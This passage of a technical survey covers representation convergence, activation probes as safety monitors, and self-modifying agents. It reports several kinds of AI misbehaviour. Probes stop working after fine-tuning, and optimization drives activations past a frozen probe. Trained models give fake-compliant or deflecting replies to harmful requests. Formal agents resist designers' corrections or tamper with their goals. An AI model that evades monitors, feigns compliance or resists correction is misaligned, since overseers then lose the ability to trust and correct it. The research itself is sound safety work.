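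A more serious limitation is that the guarantee assumes both models make the same predictions about the chosen observables. Agents often replace an ontology because it predicted badly. For example, De Blanc's two maps disagree about how many steps separate the ends of the corridor. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the chosen observables, so the guarantee can still cover the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly. They suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts compatible with theories nobody has thought of yet.

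This guarantee helps with ordinary cases but not with the difficult ones. In the physics of 1900, you could calculate the number of atoms in a diamond from its weight or its volume and always get the same answer, so the number of atoms was a natural latent over weight and volume. A physicist who knows about carbon-14 expects the two counts to differ for a few diamonds, so the new theory no longer makes the same predictions about weight and volume together. The guarantee no longer holds for these heavier diamonds, which are the ones the designers never decided how to value.

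An agent can also destroy redundancy by pursuing its goal. In the SmartVault, the pedestal and the camera normally both show whether the diamond is there, but they disagree once a plan fakes the camera's picture. A latent that is natural under ordinary conditions therefore needs another check once a powerful system chooses the conditions. The designers would have to include tampering plans in the probabilities they use to test for redundancy, and people may be unable to recognize those plans.

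Even when every condition holds, the theorem proves only that a translation exists and puts no limit on how hard it is to compute. For example, Bob's latent might be an enormous number whose smaller prime factor encodes the temperature. The number would determine the temperature, but factoring it might take longer than anybody could wait. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents "still need to do the hard work" of matching words to latents. An ontology identification method would have to do that work for a network with billions of parameters.

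### Whether trained networks share representations

Natural latents also suggest why separately trained systems might come to use the same concepts. A system that predicts one part of the world from another and can store only a little information in between benefits from storing the smallest mediator, and a natural latent is the smallest one. Wentworth and Lorell think this will often happen, and cite experiments on neural networks as evidence.

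The best-known of these experiments are in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on one statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also represented images more similarly to one another. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the fraction of the two lists that match. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or between one and two matches in ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01.

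Huh and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument. Some networks learn which observations tend to occur together. In an ideal case, the similarity such a network assigns to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

which is high when they occur together more often than chance would predict. If pictures and captions both recorded every event without losing any information, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real pictures and captions do lose information. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They also expected that systems built for one narrow task might not converge.

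Later researchers disagreed about how much the networks share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even if their representations are unrelated. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones have more layers from which to pick the best match. They shuffled the captions to measure these effects, then corrected for them. One score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. After the correction, its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a score based on shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks become alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

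Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that image and text models agree closely even on neighbors. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other vehicle. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the vision model could find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car, and their agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Longer captions increased agreement only up to a point, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain the whole gap. Image and text models seem to agree on broad categories but to arrange the members of each category differently.

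Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the disagreement to how strict the tests are. Ten neighbors out of 15 million are far closer together than ten out of 1,024, so the larger collection tests for finer agreement. Koepke and colleagues make the same point, but their comparison with same-data pairs suggests that the difference between pictures and text is still real. Shi and colleagues also argue, against Gröger and colleagues, that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers take the best score over many layers. With the layer fixed in advance, the upward trend in corrected CKA remained, so they consider global convergence an open question.

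*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that networks share a large-scale structure of relations rather than exact distances. The evidence came from spanning trees, which link all the inputs with the smallest total distance. A re-examination found that about 88 percent of the links shared by image and text models joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so the spanning-tree test mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor test.

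Shared structure can also come from the models' architecture rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights had more similar representations (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Networks with the same architecture transform the same text in similar ways before they have learned anything. Trained models may still have learned concepts in common, but a high similarity score is weak evidence of this without a comparison to untrained models.

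The training method also affects whether concepts carry over. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about simple networks in which every layer is linear. Most of the best solutions for these networks don't share a representation, but stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, finds ones that do, up to a rotation. If this holds more widely, a successor trained by a different method might perform equally well but organize its concepts differently.

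None of these scores directly tests Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. The theorem guarantees that one latent is some function of another, but that function may rearrange all the distances. Two networks could have no neighbors in common, and the temperature of the gas could still be computed from either one. Identical arrangements wouldn't be enough to preserve a goal, either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't establish what they represent, and that researchers need to study how a system uses them in its tasks.

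How far a designer can rely on a concept carrying over depends on the concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an advanced system that has learned to recognize dogs has little reason to replace that concept, but would probably replace much of our physics. The broad agreement between image and text models supports the claim about dogs. But those models disagree on finer structure, which some goals depend on. For example, a real diamond and a good fake belong to the same broad category for most purposes, so a goal that depends on the difference between them needs that finer structure.

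## Objectives written in a network's own activations

Further training can change a system's representation without replacing its network. For example, the cleaning robot's feature 212 stopped tracking crumbs after its engineers retrained the network. In 2026, several groups studied the same problem in language models. Some used small classifiers to monitor a model's internal signals for a property such as harmfulness, and checked whether the classifiers still worked after more training. One group also trained models to satisfy the classifier.

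### Reading a property from a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result to it. The list after a given layer is the activation at that layer. It has 2,048 numbers in a small model such as Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

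A linear probe is a simple way to get a yes-or-no property out of an activation h. Researchers collect texts labelled, say, harmful or harmless and run the model on them. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant b that make the score

z(h) = w · h + b

positive for the harmful texts and negative for the harmless ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cutoff at z = 0 is a flat boundary across that direction.

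The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the share of pairs in the wrong order, from 5 to 10 percent. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every score dropped by the same large amount, even though the probe would then classify every text as harmless.

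Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. Engineers leave a large matrix of weights unchanged and train two thin matrices, whose product is added to it as a correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Such a small correction might leave the representation almost unchanged.

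### Frozen probes after routine updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes trained on a model's activations still work after the model is updated. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect four properties: whether a request is harmful, whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a text contains personal information, and whether a request is unsafe or only sounds unsafe. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways, left the probes unchanged, and compared their AUC on the same test texts before and after.

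Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The other seven were fine-tuning: three LoRA corrections, the same three merged permanently into the weights, and one QLoRA correction, which engineers train on top of an already quantized model. With six layers and five versions of each probe, the design had 2,880 combinations, or cells. Some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520.

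| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 AUC | Fell below 0.70 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization methods aim to keep a model's outputs the same, and they also seem to leave its activations almost unchanged. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging a correction into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how engineers run the model.

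The percentages look more precise than they are. The cells in each group of five differ only in which 85 percent of the training texts were used to train the probe, and the merged corrections repeat the unmerged ones, so the fine-tuning figures come from about four training runs per model. Still, this imprecision is too small to explain the gap between 2 percent and 43 percent.

The property a probe detected mattered as much as the update. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC in 57 percent of cells, compared with 36 percent for harmfulness and only 8 percent for truly unsafe requests. One fine-tuning run trained refusal and safety behavior, so retraining a behavior doesn't have to break the related probe. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow surface detail, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad idea like harmfulness. However, two of the seven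 fine-tuning conditions directly retrained how the model handles personal information, which probably explains part of the loss.

The layer also matters. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that a common form of reinforcement learning barely changed a model's early layers but strongly reorganized the middle and late ones. An objective written in terms of early activations might therefore last longer, if the property can be read from them.

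### Repairing a probe without new labels

In a sample of 42 cells, new probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. The models still represented the property, but in a different direction from the old probe's.

Training new probes requires labelled texts, but Duan also tried a repair that needs only unlabelled ones. An engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation h into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then scores A·h instead of h. Duan tested this on a separate set of 216 cells. In 105, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and the repair worked in all of the other 111.

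Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90. Typical results were much better than this lenient standard required. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and probes for harmfulness slightly exceeded their original score. When Duan shuffled the pairs, so that the matrix matched each new activation to the old activation for a different prompt, the probes got worse.

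This repair holds fixed the old probe and the old model's activations on a set of prompts. An engineer who deletes the old model without saving those activations can't use the repair. The method also treats every difference between the models as drift to undo. If fine-tuning taught the model a new distinction that matters to the objective, a matrix fitted to reproduce the old activations might erase it.

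Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by the angles between its activation and the activations of several hundred anchor texts. They train the probe on those angles, so they don't need to fit a matrix. If training rotates all the activations together, the angles between them stay the same. They designed the method mainly for moving probes between separately trained models, but they also fine-tuned two Qwen models with LoRA and QLoRA and found that a version using activations from every layer held up better than ordinary probes.

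Training does more than rotate a network's activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small language models from scratch on artificial stories, so it was possible to know exactly what each activation should contain. In all three runs, the accuracy of probes fitted partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. The best rotation of the new activations recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Full recovery required an affine map, which can also stretch, skew and shift the activations. Dingeto fitted such maps to about 7,000 pairs of activations, without labels, and they restored the probes in all nine cases, three with probes that had gone out of date and six with probes moved between separately trained models. Stretching and shifting both change the angles between activations, so the anchor-text method would probably have been less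 reliable here.

Dingeto's probes failed much more completely than Duan's, most of which remained usable. This is probably because Dingeto continued to train small models from scratch, while Duan added small corrections to models that had finished training. Both found that the information survived and that an unlabelled map could recover it.

Sometimes the information itself disappears. Dingeto gave another model, Pythia-160M, an extra training objective that made it easy to read from an activation which of 64 chosen words had appeared recently. New probes did this with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto then dropped the extra objective and continued the ordinary training. New probes scored only 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps and about 0.80 after 2,000, little better than on a model that had never had the extra objective. Realigning an old probe would not have helped, since even new ones could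 no longer read the words well. Applying the extra objective on every tenth step preserved most of the information, so a property that a model doesn't need for its main task may stay readable only while training for it continues.

Engineers can also try to keep the representation from changing. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that limits how far fine-tuning rotates the main directions of a model's weights. The method kept the model's activations closer to the originals than ordinary fine-tuning did. Old probes should therefore keep working longer, though the limit may prevent some changes that engineers want.

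### Training a model to satisfy a probe

A probe that only monitors a model can go out of date by accident, but when the probe is the training objective, training pushes the model's activations toward whatever the probe scores well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, used probes as training objectives for two goals. The first was to get harmless replies from two models that rarely refused anything: Mistral 7B, which had not been trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals. The second was to get honest replies from Qwen3-14B.

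For harmlessness, they fitted the first probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from an existing dataset, giving every token the label of the reply it belonged to. Then they had the model write its own replies to a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts. The probe scored each token, and the researchers adjusted a LoRA correction to reduce this loss:

L = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ)

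T is the set of tokens in the model's replies, hₜ is the activation at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k. Some versions used one probe and others used sixteen. With one probe, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and a token that scores −1 or lower adds nothing. The first term therefore pushes every activation to the harmless side of the boundary until its score reaches −1.

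The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare the robot's two maps. Here it measures how far the new model's predictions (p_θ) have moved from the original model's (p_base) on a fixed pool of ordinary instructions. The number β sets the term's weight.

The researchers first kept the probe frozen. Its part of the loss fell to zero, as intended, but the replies remained harmful. An automatic judge's average rating of their harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. This was reward hacking inside the network, because the activations for harmful and harmless texts had moved together, in the direction that lowers the probe's score, until both lay on the harmless side of its boundary. The two groups were still as easy to tell apart as before, but the boundary was no longer between them.

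In other runs, the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model. They ran the same 1,500 labelled replies through the current model and trained the probe further on the new activations. Moving all the activations together no longer helped for long, because the boundary moved with them. This time the model's replies became much less harmful. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, the models kept at least 95 percent of their original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

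During training, the probe's direction turned by as much as 90 degrees, so the vector that defined the objective could end up with no component along the original one. Training a new probe from scratch after each step worked about as well, so the probe didn't need continuity either. The set of labelled replies, which the researchers controlled, stayed fixed. The model could change how it represented those replies, but not the replies themselves or their labels. The labels anchored the objective, as they do for the SmartVault's reporter.

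Training also improved honesty on a test that compares what a model claims under pressure with what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47 percent to 63 percent with one updated probe, and to 75 percent with a set of sixteen linear probes. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed records, while a trained one objected that the animal was real.

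A common worry about such training is that a model will learn to hide a property from probes instead of losing the behavior. To check, the researchers fitted new probes to the finished models. The new probes separated harmful from harmless texts with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 (0.88 to 0.89 for the original models), and honest from dishonest texts with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 (0.99 for the original models). This is good evidence against hiding, but the training lasted at most 50 steps, so the study leaves open what would happen under stronger optimization.

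### When a frozen probe keeps its direction

A probe's cutoff can go out of date even if nobody trains against the probe. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Training also rewarded the answer "yes" without a valid proof, and in some runs the model came to give this answer to most puzzles, including those where it was wrong. In those runs, a probe fitted before training still separated the "yes" puzzles from the "no" puzzles, but its original cutoff put 55 to 98 percent of the "no" puzzles in the "yes" group, matching the model's new answers instead of the correct ones. In runs where the model stayed honest, or became honest again, the old cutoff was right at least 91 percent of the time.

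The frozen probes in the Zurich and Tübingen study failed in a similar way. Their direction still separated the two groups, so a new cutoff might have been enough to make them useful as monitors again. Checking only the AUC would miss this fault. In Duan's probes, the direction itself no longer ranked the texts as well, so the AUC fell, and moving the cutoff can't fix that.

How training uses the probe's score may also matter. In the Zurich and Tübingen study, the training procedure calculated exactly how each adjustable weight affected the probe's score and changed the weights accordingly, so it had direct information about which way to move the activations. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 result by Fel and colleagues, who found that a frozen probe stays largely reliable if training uses its score without calculating these effects through the probe. Training that rewards a model only for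 its final score has to find changes by trial and error, and a change in behavior may be easier to find than a shift in the activations.

### Harmless answers to a different question

A probe can mark a region of activations to avoid, but it doesn't specify what the model should write instead. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one of the trained Llama models replied that a "bomb" in cooking is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. At the checkpoints selected from runs with updated probes, at most 1 percent of replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Many replies changed the subject to something harmless. Others seemed to comply but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition or nonsense.

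The loss function helps explain this. A recipe, a fake program and a string of repeated words can all have activations on the harmless side of the boundary, so the first term treats them as equally good. The second term applies only to ordinary instructions, so it does little to preserve sensible replies to harmful ones. Neither model had a strong tendency to refuse that it could revert to. The honesty runs had no such breakdown, perhaps because Qwen3-14B already gave honest answers when nobody pressured it.

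The original aim largely survived if it was to stop the models from producing harmful text, but not if it was to create a model that recognizes a dangerous request and openly declines it. A reply that pretends to comply is also dishonest, but the labels covered only harm, so the probe was not trained to penalize it.

Thin evidence suggests that the model still understood the request. A new probe, run over another reply that turned a bomb into a dish, gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", even though the reply as a whole was harmless. The probe may have been reacting only to the word. But new probes could still separate harmful from harmless texts in general, so the models had kept the distinction and changed what they wrote.

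Refitting the probes more often would not fix this, since the updated probes already tracked the labelled distinction well. The researchers would need to add information about what a good reply looks like, for example by also training on written refusals. They suggest that training against probes could complement this kind of ordinary safety training.

### Seven directions that stayed useful

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found a fixed set of directions that stayed useful despite how much fine-tuning moves activations. They were looking for emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from one narrow subject, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

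They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each one, they gave the original model instructions that expressed the trait and instructions that contradicted it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction, d. They never refitted these directions. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations, and calculated how far the average had moved along each direction since the start:

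Δs = (h̄_now − h̄_start) · d

A second model, fitted to earlier training runs with known outcomes, converted the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues tested it on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning on three new datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its scored answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones, with an AUC of 0.989. It usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the bad behavior appeared, so it is more useful as a low-compute test than as an early warning.

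This is consistent with Duan's results. Drift causes errors in a probe that judges individual texts, because the probe needs an activation to mean the same thing before and after training. Nghiem and colleagues instead measure the drift itself, using the old directions as a fixed reference for how far the model has moved. Their method would work even if "honesty" in the new model no longer lay exactly along the old honesty direction. They did not show that each direction kept its original meaning, and they advise against treating the seven directions as separate probes for the traits.

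The choice of directions still mattered. The monitor missed 44 percent of the dangerous checkpoints with seven random directions and 37 percent with directions for seven unrelated qualities, such as humor and formality. It also didn't rely on distance alone. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Safe training moved Llama 72 percent as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor raised few false alarms because the pattern across the seven directions was different.

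Conditions were also easier than in the other studies. Each model was fine-tuned with a short LoRA run on 1,000 examples, whereas Dingeto's small models went through 1,500 more steps of general training. The fine-tuning also didn't reward a model for a good reading on the seven directions. If somebody used them as an objective, as the Zurich and Tübingen researchers did with their frozen probe, training could well change the activations so that they gave safe readings, without changing the model's behavior.

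Besides the fixed directions, the monitor relied on a fixed calibration from labelled training runs to convert drift into a prediction, and this calibration transferred less well. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA correction, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but it missed about 22 percent of the dangerous ones at the old alarm threshold. Activations reached their full drift within about 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, so a given distance no longer indicated the same level of danger. The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned before fine-tuning began, because it measures only change from the starting point. Recalibrating it didn't make it reliable on those models.

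## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

In the fine-tuning studies, people decided when and how to change a model. An agent with access to its own code could make such changes itself, and could replace its goal with one that is easier to satisfy. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems would instead protect their utility functions from modification. Later researchers formalized the argument and proved that it holds for some designs and fails for others.

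### Why an agent might keep its goal

Editing a goal is an action, and an agent judges actions by their consequences. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning books, its future self will destroy the things it now values. An agent that foresees this will refuse the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) likewise predicts that a chess robot would resist attempts to add checkers to its utility function, because it would then play less chess.

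Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the agent's utility function is a physical thing. A strange agent might value having a utility function of zero stored inside it. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, then show its rivals the new function to deter them. Revenge is the most realistic case, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a peaceful version of it, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honors contracts, which would make it easier to make deals.

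*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) contains a test for whether a goal gives an agent an incentive to tamper with that goal. Suppose an agent expects an outcome worth 5, as measured by its current goal, if it keeps that goal, and 8 if it visibly adopts a desire for revenge. The test caps the value of any future with a changed goal at the value the agent would get by keeping the current one, so the 8 becomes a 5 and adopting the desire for revenge is no longer better than doing nothing. The cap changes which actions are best, which shows that the original goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper with it.

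Some philosophers reject the argument for goal preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it still has. A critic on LessWrong simplified one of their examples. Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, but she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall, so on this view she is never irrational. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

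They disagree about which goal should be used to judge the second day. Another commenter put the choice in symbols, with Vₜ as the agent's goal and sₜ as the state of the world at time t. An agent could maximize Σ V₀(sₜ), which scores every future state by today's goal, or Σ Vₜ(sₜ), which scores each state by the goal the agent has at that time. An agent that maximized the second sum would want to give itself very easy goals. Southan replied that the paper claims only that abandoning a goal breaks no rule of instrumental rationality, not that agents would behave this way. Southan also agreed that people might well build AIs that score the future by their present goal. The paper seems right about its narrow claim. Whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it scores the future, which its designers can choose.

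### A machine that needs a proof before it edits

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already described an agent that scores changes to itself by its present goal. A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the environment and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other looks for replacements for the machine's software, along with proofs that they are worth adopting. The machine switches to a replacement once it has proved that switching yields more utility than not switching. In the standard version, utility is the expected sum of future rewards,

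u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and T is the end of the machine's life.

The machine can change almost everything about itself. It might double the speed of its proof search, plan experiments, or spend ten years of a hundred-year lifetime building faster hardware. If repeating one simple action forever would earn the most reward, it might delete its proof searcher. It can also replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better, judged by the old one. The hardware controls a few variables, such as the clock and the input channel, and the new software can't overwrite them.

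The proofs start from an initial set of axioms that describe how the hardware behaves, what resources operations use, which inputs count as rewards, what the environment might do, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the initial software, and the utility function. The machine can revise these axioms too, for example by adding theorems it has derived from them to speed up later proofs.

This rule accounts for later improvements, because not switching means continuing to search, and the value of continuing includes any better replacement the machine might find. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for one of those. Schmidhuber concludes that every such change is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent.

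Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to reject any rewrite it can't prove useful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. A false axiom could do more damage, because the machine adds its observations to its proofs as theorems. If an observation contradicted an axiom about the environment, standard logic would allow the machine to prove anything, including that a destructive rewrite was useful. Schmidhuber notes that axioms stated as probabilities needn't contradict surprising observations, but the designers still decide at the start which environments the machine considers possible.

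A machine that considers only immediate gains could also lose its ability to learn reliably. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies agents that make an edit whenever they can prove that it immediately raises their utility. Such an edit might help an agent fit the data it has seen while also enlarging the range of models it can adopt. If that range grows without limit, a good fit to past data no longer guarantees good predictions. Schmidhuber's rule counts long-term effects, so it could avoid this in principle, but only if the machine could prove what those effects were.

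### Three ways to value an edit

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) set aside proofs and asked what a perfectly rational agent would do. In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. Choosing the current function again leaves it unchanged. The environment responds with a percept, which is everything the agent observes at that step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each later step by another factor of γ.

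One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility function returns the reward the agent receives for legal moves and wins. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace this function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the original utility function assigns 0.6 per step to honest play and 0.1 per step to play after the edit, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A constant value per step then adds up to ten times that value (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10), so honest play is worth 6 in total. Suppose also that the agent makes one last good move along with the edit, because the new function takes over only at the next step. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that value the edit differently.

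| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value without the edit | Value with the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have by then | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect 1 at every step. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, so the edit seems to make no difference. The realistic agent predicts that its edited self will stop trying. It expects 0.6 for the last good move and 0.1 a step afterwards, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. Any of the agents that made the edit would in fact achieve this same total, measured by the original function.

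Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem for each agent.

- For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to switch to a function that returns 1 whatever happens. At worst, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score.
- For an ignorant agent, edits don't affect the value it calculates. It may edit itself or not, and could damage itself by accident.
- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original function. This holds in every situation the agent actually reaches, though a later policy could be bad in situations it never gets into.

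The proof of the last theorem is short. Suppose the agent adopted a policy that would act worse than the old one after some possible percept. The agent gives every possible percept a nonzero probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the old one, and an optimal agent would not have adopted it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. Everitt and colleagues concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since they maximize the quantity that defines good performance. Hibbard showed earlier that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. But this is also true of ignorant agents, which can still choose an equally valued policy that does modify them. The new theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

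Everitt, Lea and Hutter point out that common learning algorithms don't meet the theorem's conditions. Model-free agents learn which actions bring reward without predicting the future, so they can't use their current utility function to evaluate it. Q-learning, a standard method, works as if the agent will always act optimally later, so it ignores how an edit would change the agent's behavior. And if a system learns its reward function from data, the learned function may favor self-modification. The theorem also covers only edits to the utility function, so a realistic chess agent might leave its function alone and hack the chess program to report wins.

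In this model, the agent keeps its own goal fixed. If the designers made a mistake, a realistic agent will resist their corrections. If they meant it to refine its goal as it learned more, it will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the point to the people who specify and enforce the goal: if they obstruct the agent, it has an incentive to change what they do. For this reason, some researchers have considered making agents ignorant on purpose. An agent that plans as if nobody will ever shut it down or edit its software has no reason to prevent either, but it also has no reason to avoid damaging itself.

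### Small mistakes that grow

Nobody can build a perfect optimizer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied realistic agents that are only close to perfect. An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choices have an expected discounted value within ε of the best possible. If it can't modify itself, it stays within ε at every step. If it can, its expected loss from step t onwards may be as large as

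min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)),

which grows exponentially until the agent has lost everything there is to lose.

In the chess example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent adopts a policy that plays 38 honest moves and makes the edit along with the last one. From then on, its play is worth 1 in total instead of 6, a loss of 5. But the agent discounts that loss by a factor of 0.9³⁸, so at the start it amounts to only about 0.09, which is less than ε. The agent therefore counts as a 0.1-optimizer on the first move, even though it stops trying to win after 38 moves.

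Imperfect knowledge does only limited harm to an agent that can modify itself. Tětek and colleagues considered agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong utility functions, beliefs or discount factors. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 a step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of a possible 10. If its predictions of the next percept are off by 0.01 in total variation, it loses at most about 1.65. These limits stay the same however long the agent runs, and they are no higher than for an agent that can't modify itself. The agent rejects any edit that looks worse by its slightly wrong goal, so the error doesn't grow, but the agent won't correct it either.

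The exponential decay is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict it for every imperfect agent. They assume that the agent can make any edit at any time, that edits have no direct effect on its utility or its environment, that nobody corrects it, and that it runs forever. Discounting matters most, because someone who cares as little about the distant future as the agent does has lost only 0.09. But the decay is a serious problem for people who care about the long run and added a discount factor only to make planning manageable.

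### A vocabulary that never changes

In all these models, a utility function assigns numbers to histories of actions and percepts. The chess agent's function, for instance, returns the reward given in the latest percept. The lists of possible actions and percepts stay the same however much the agent revises its theory of the world, so it can't have an ontological crisis, and neither can AIXI.

The goal of De Blanc's robot refers to squares on a map. When the robot adopts a new map with five squares, it needs to translate its goal before it can score the future as a realistic agent does. The realistic agent's rule doesn't determine which translation to choose, but once the robot adopts one, it will protect that translation from change.

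A Gödel machine with such a goal would have a similar problem. It can replace its utility function only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one, which it can't do if the old one doesn't apply to the new states. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues gives good reason to think that a realistic agent won't deliberately discard its goal, but it doesn't cover an agent whose goal no longer applies.

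### Does radical inquiry require value drift?

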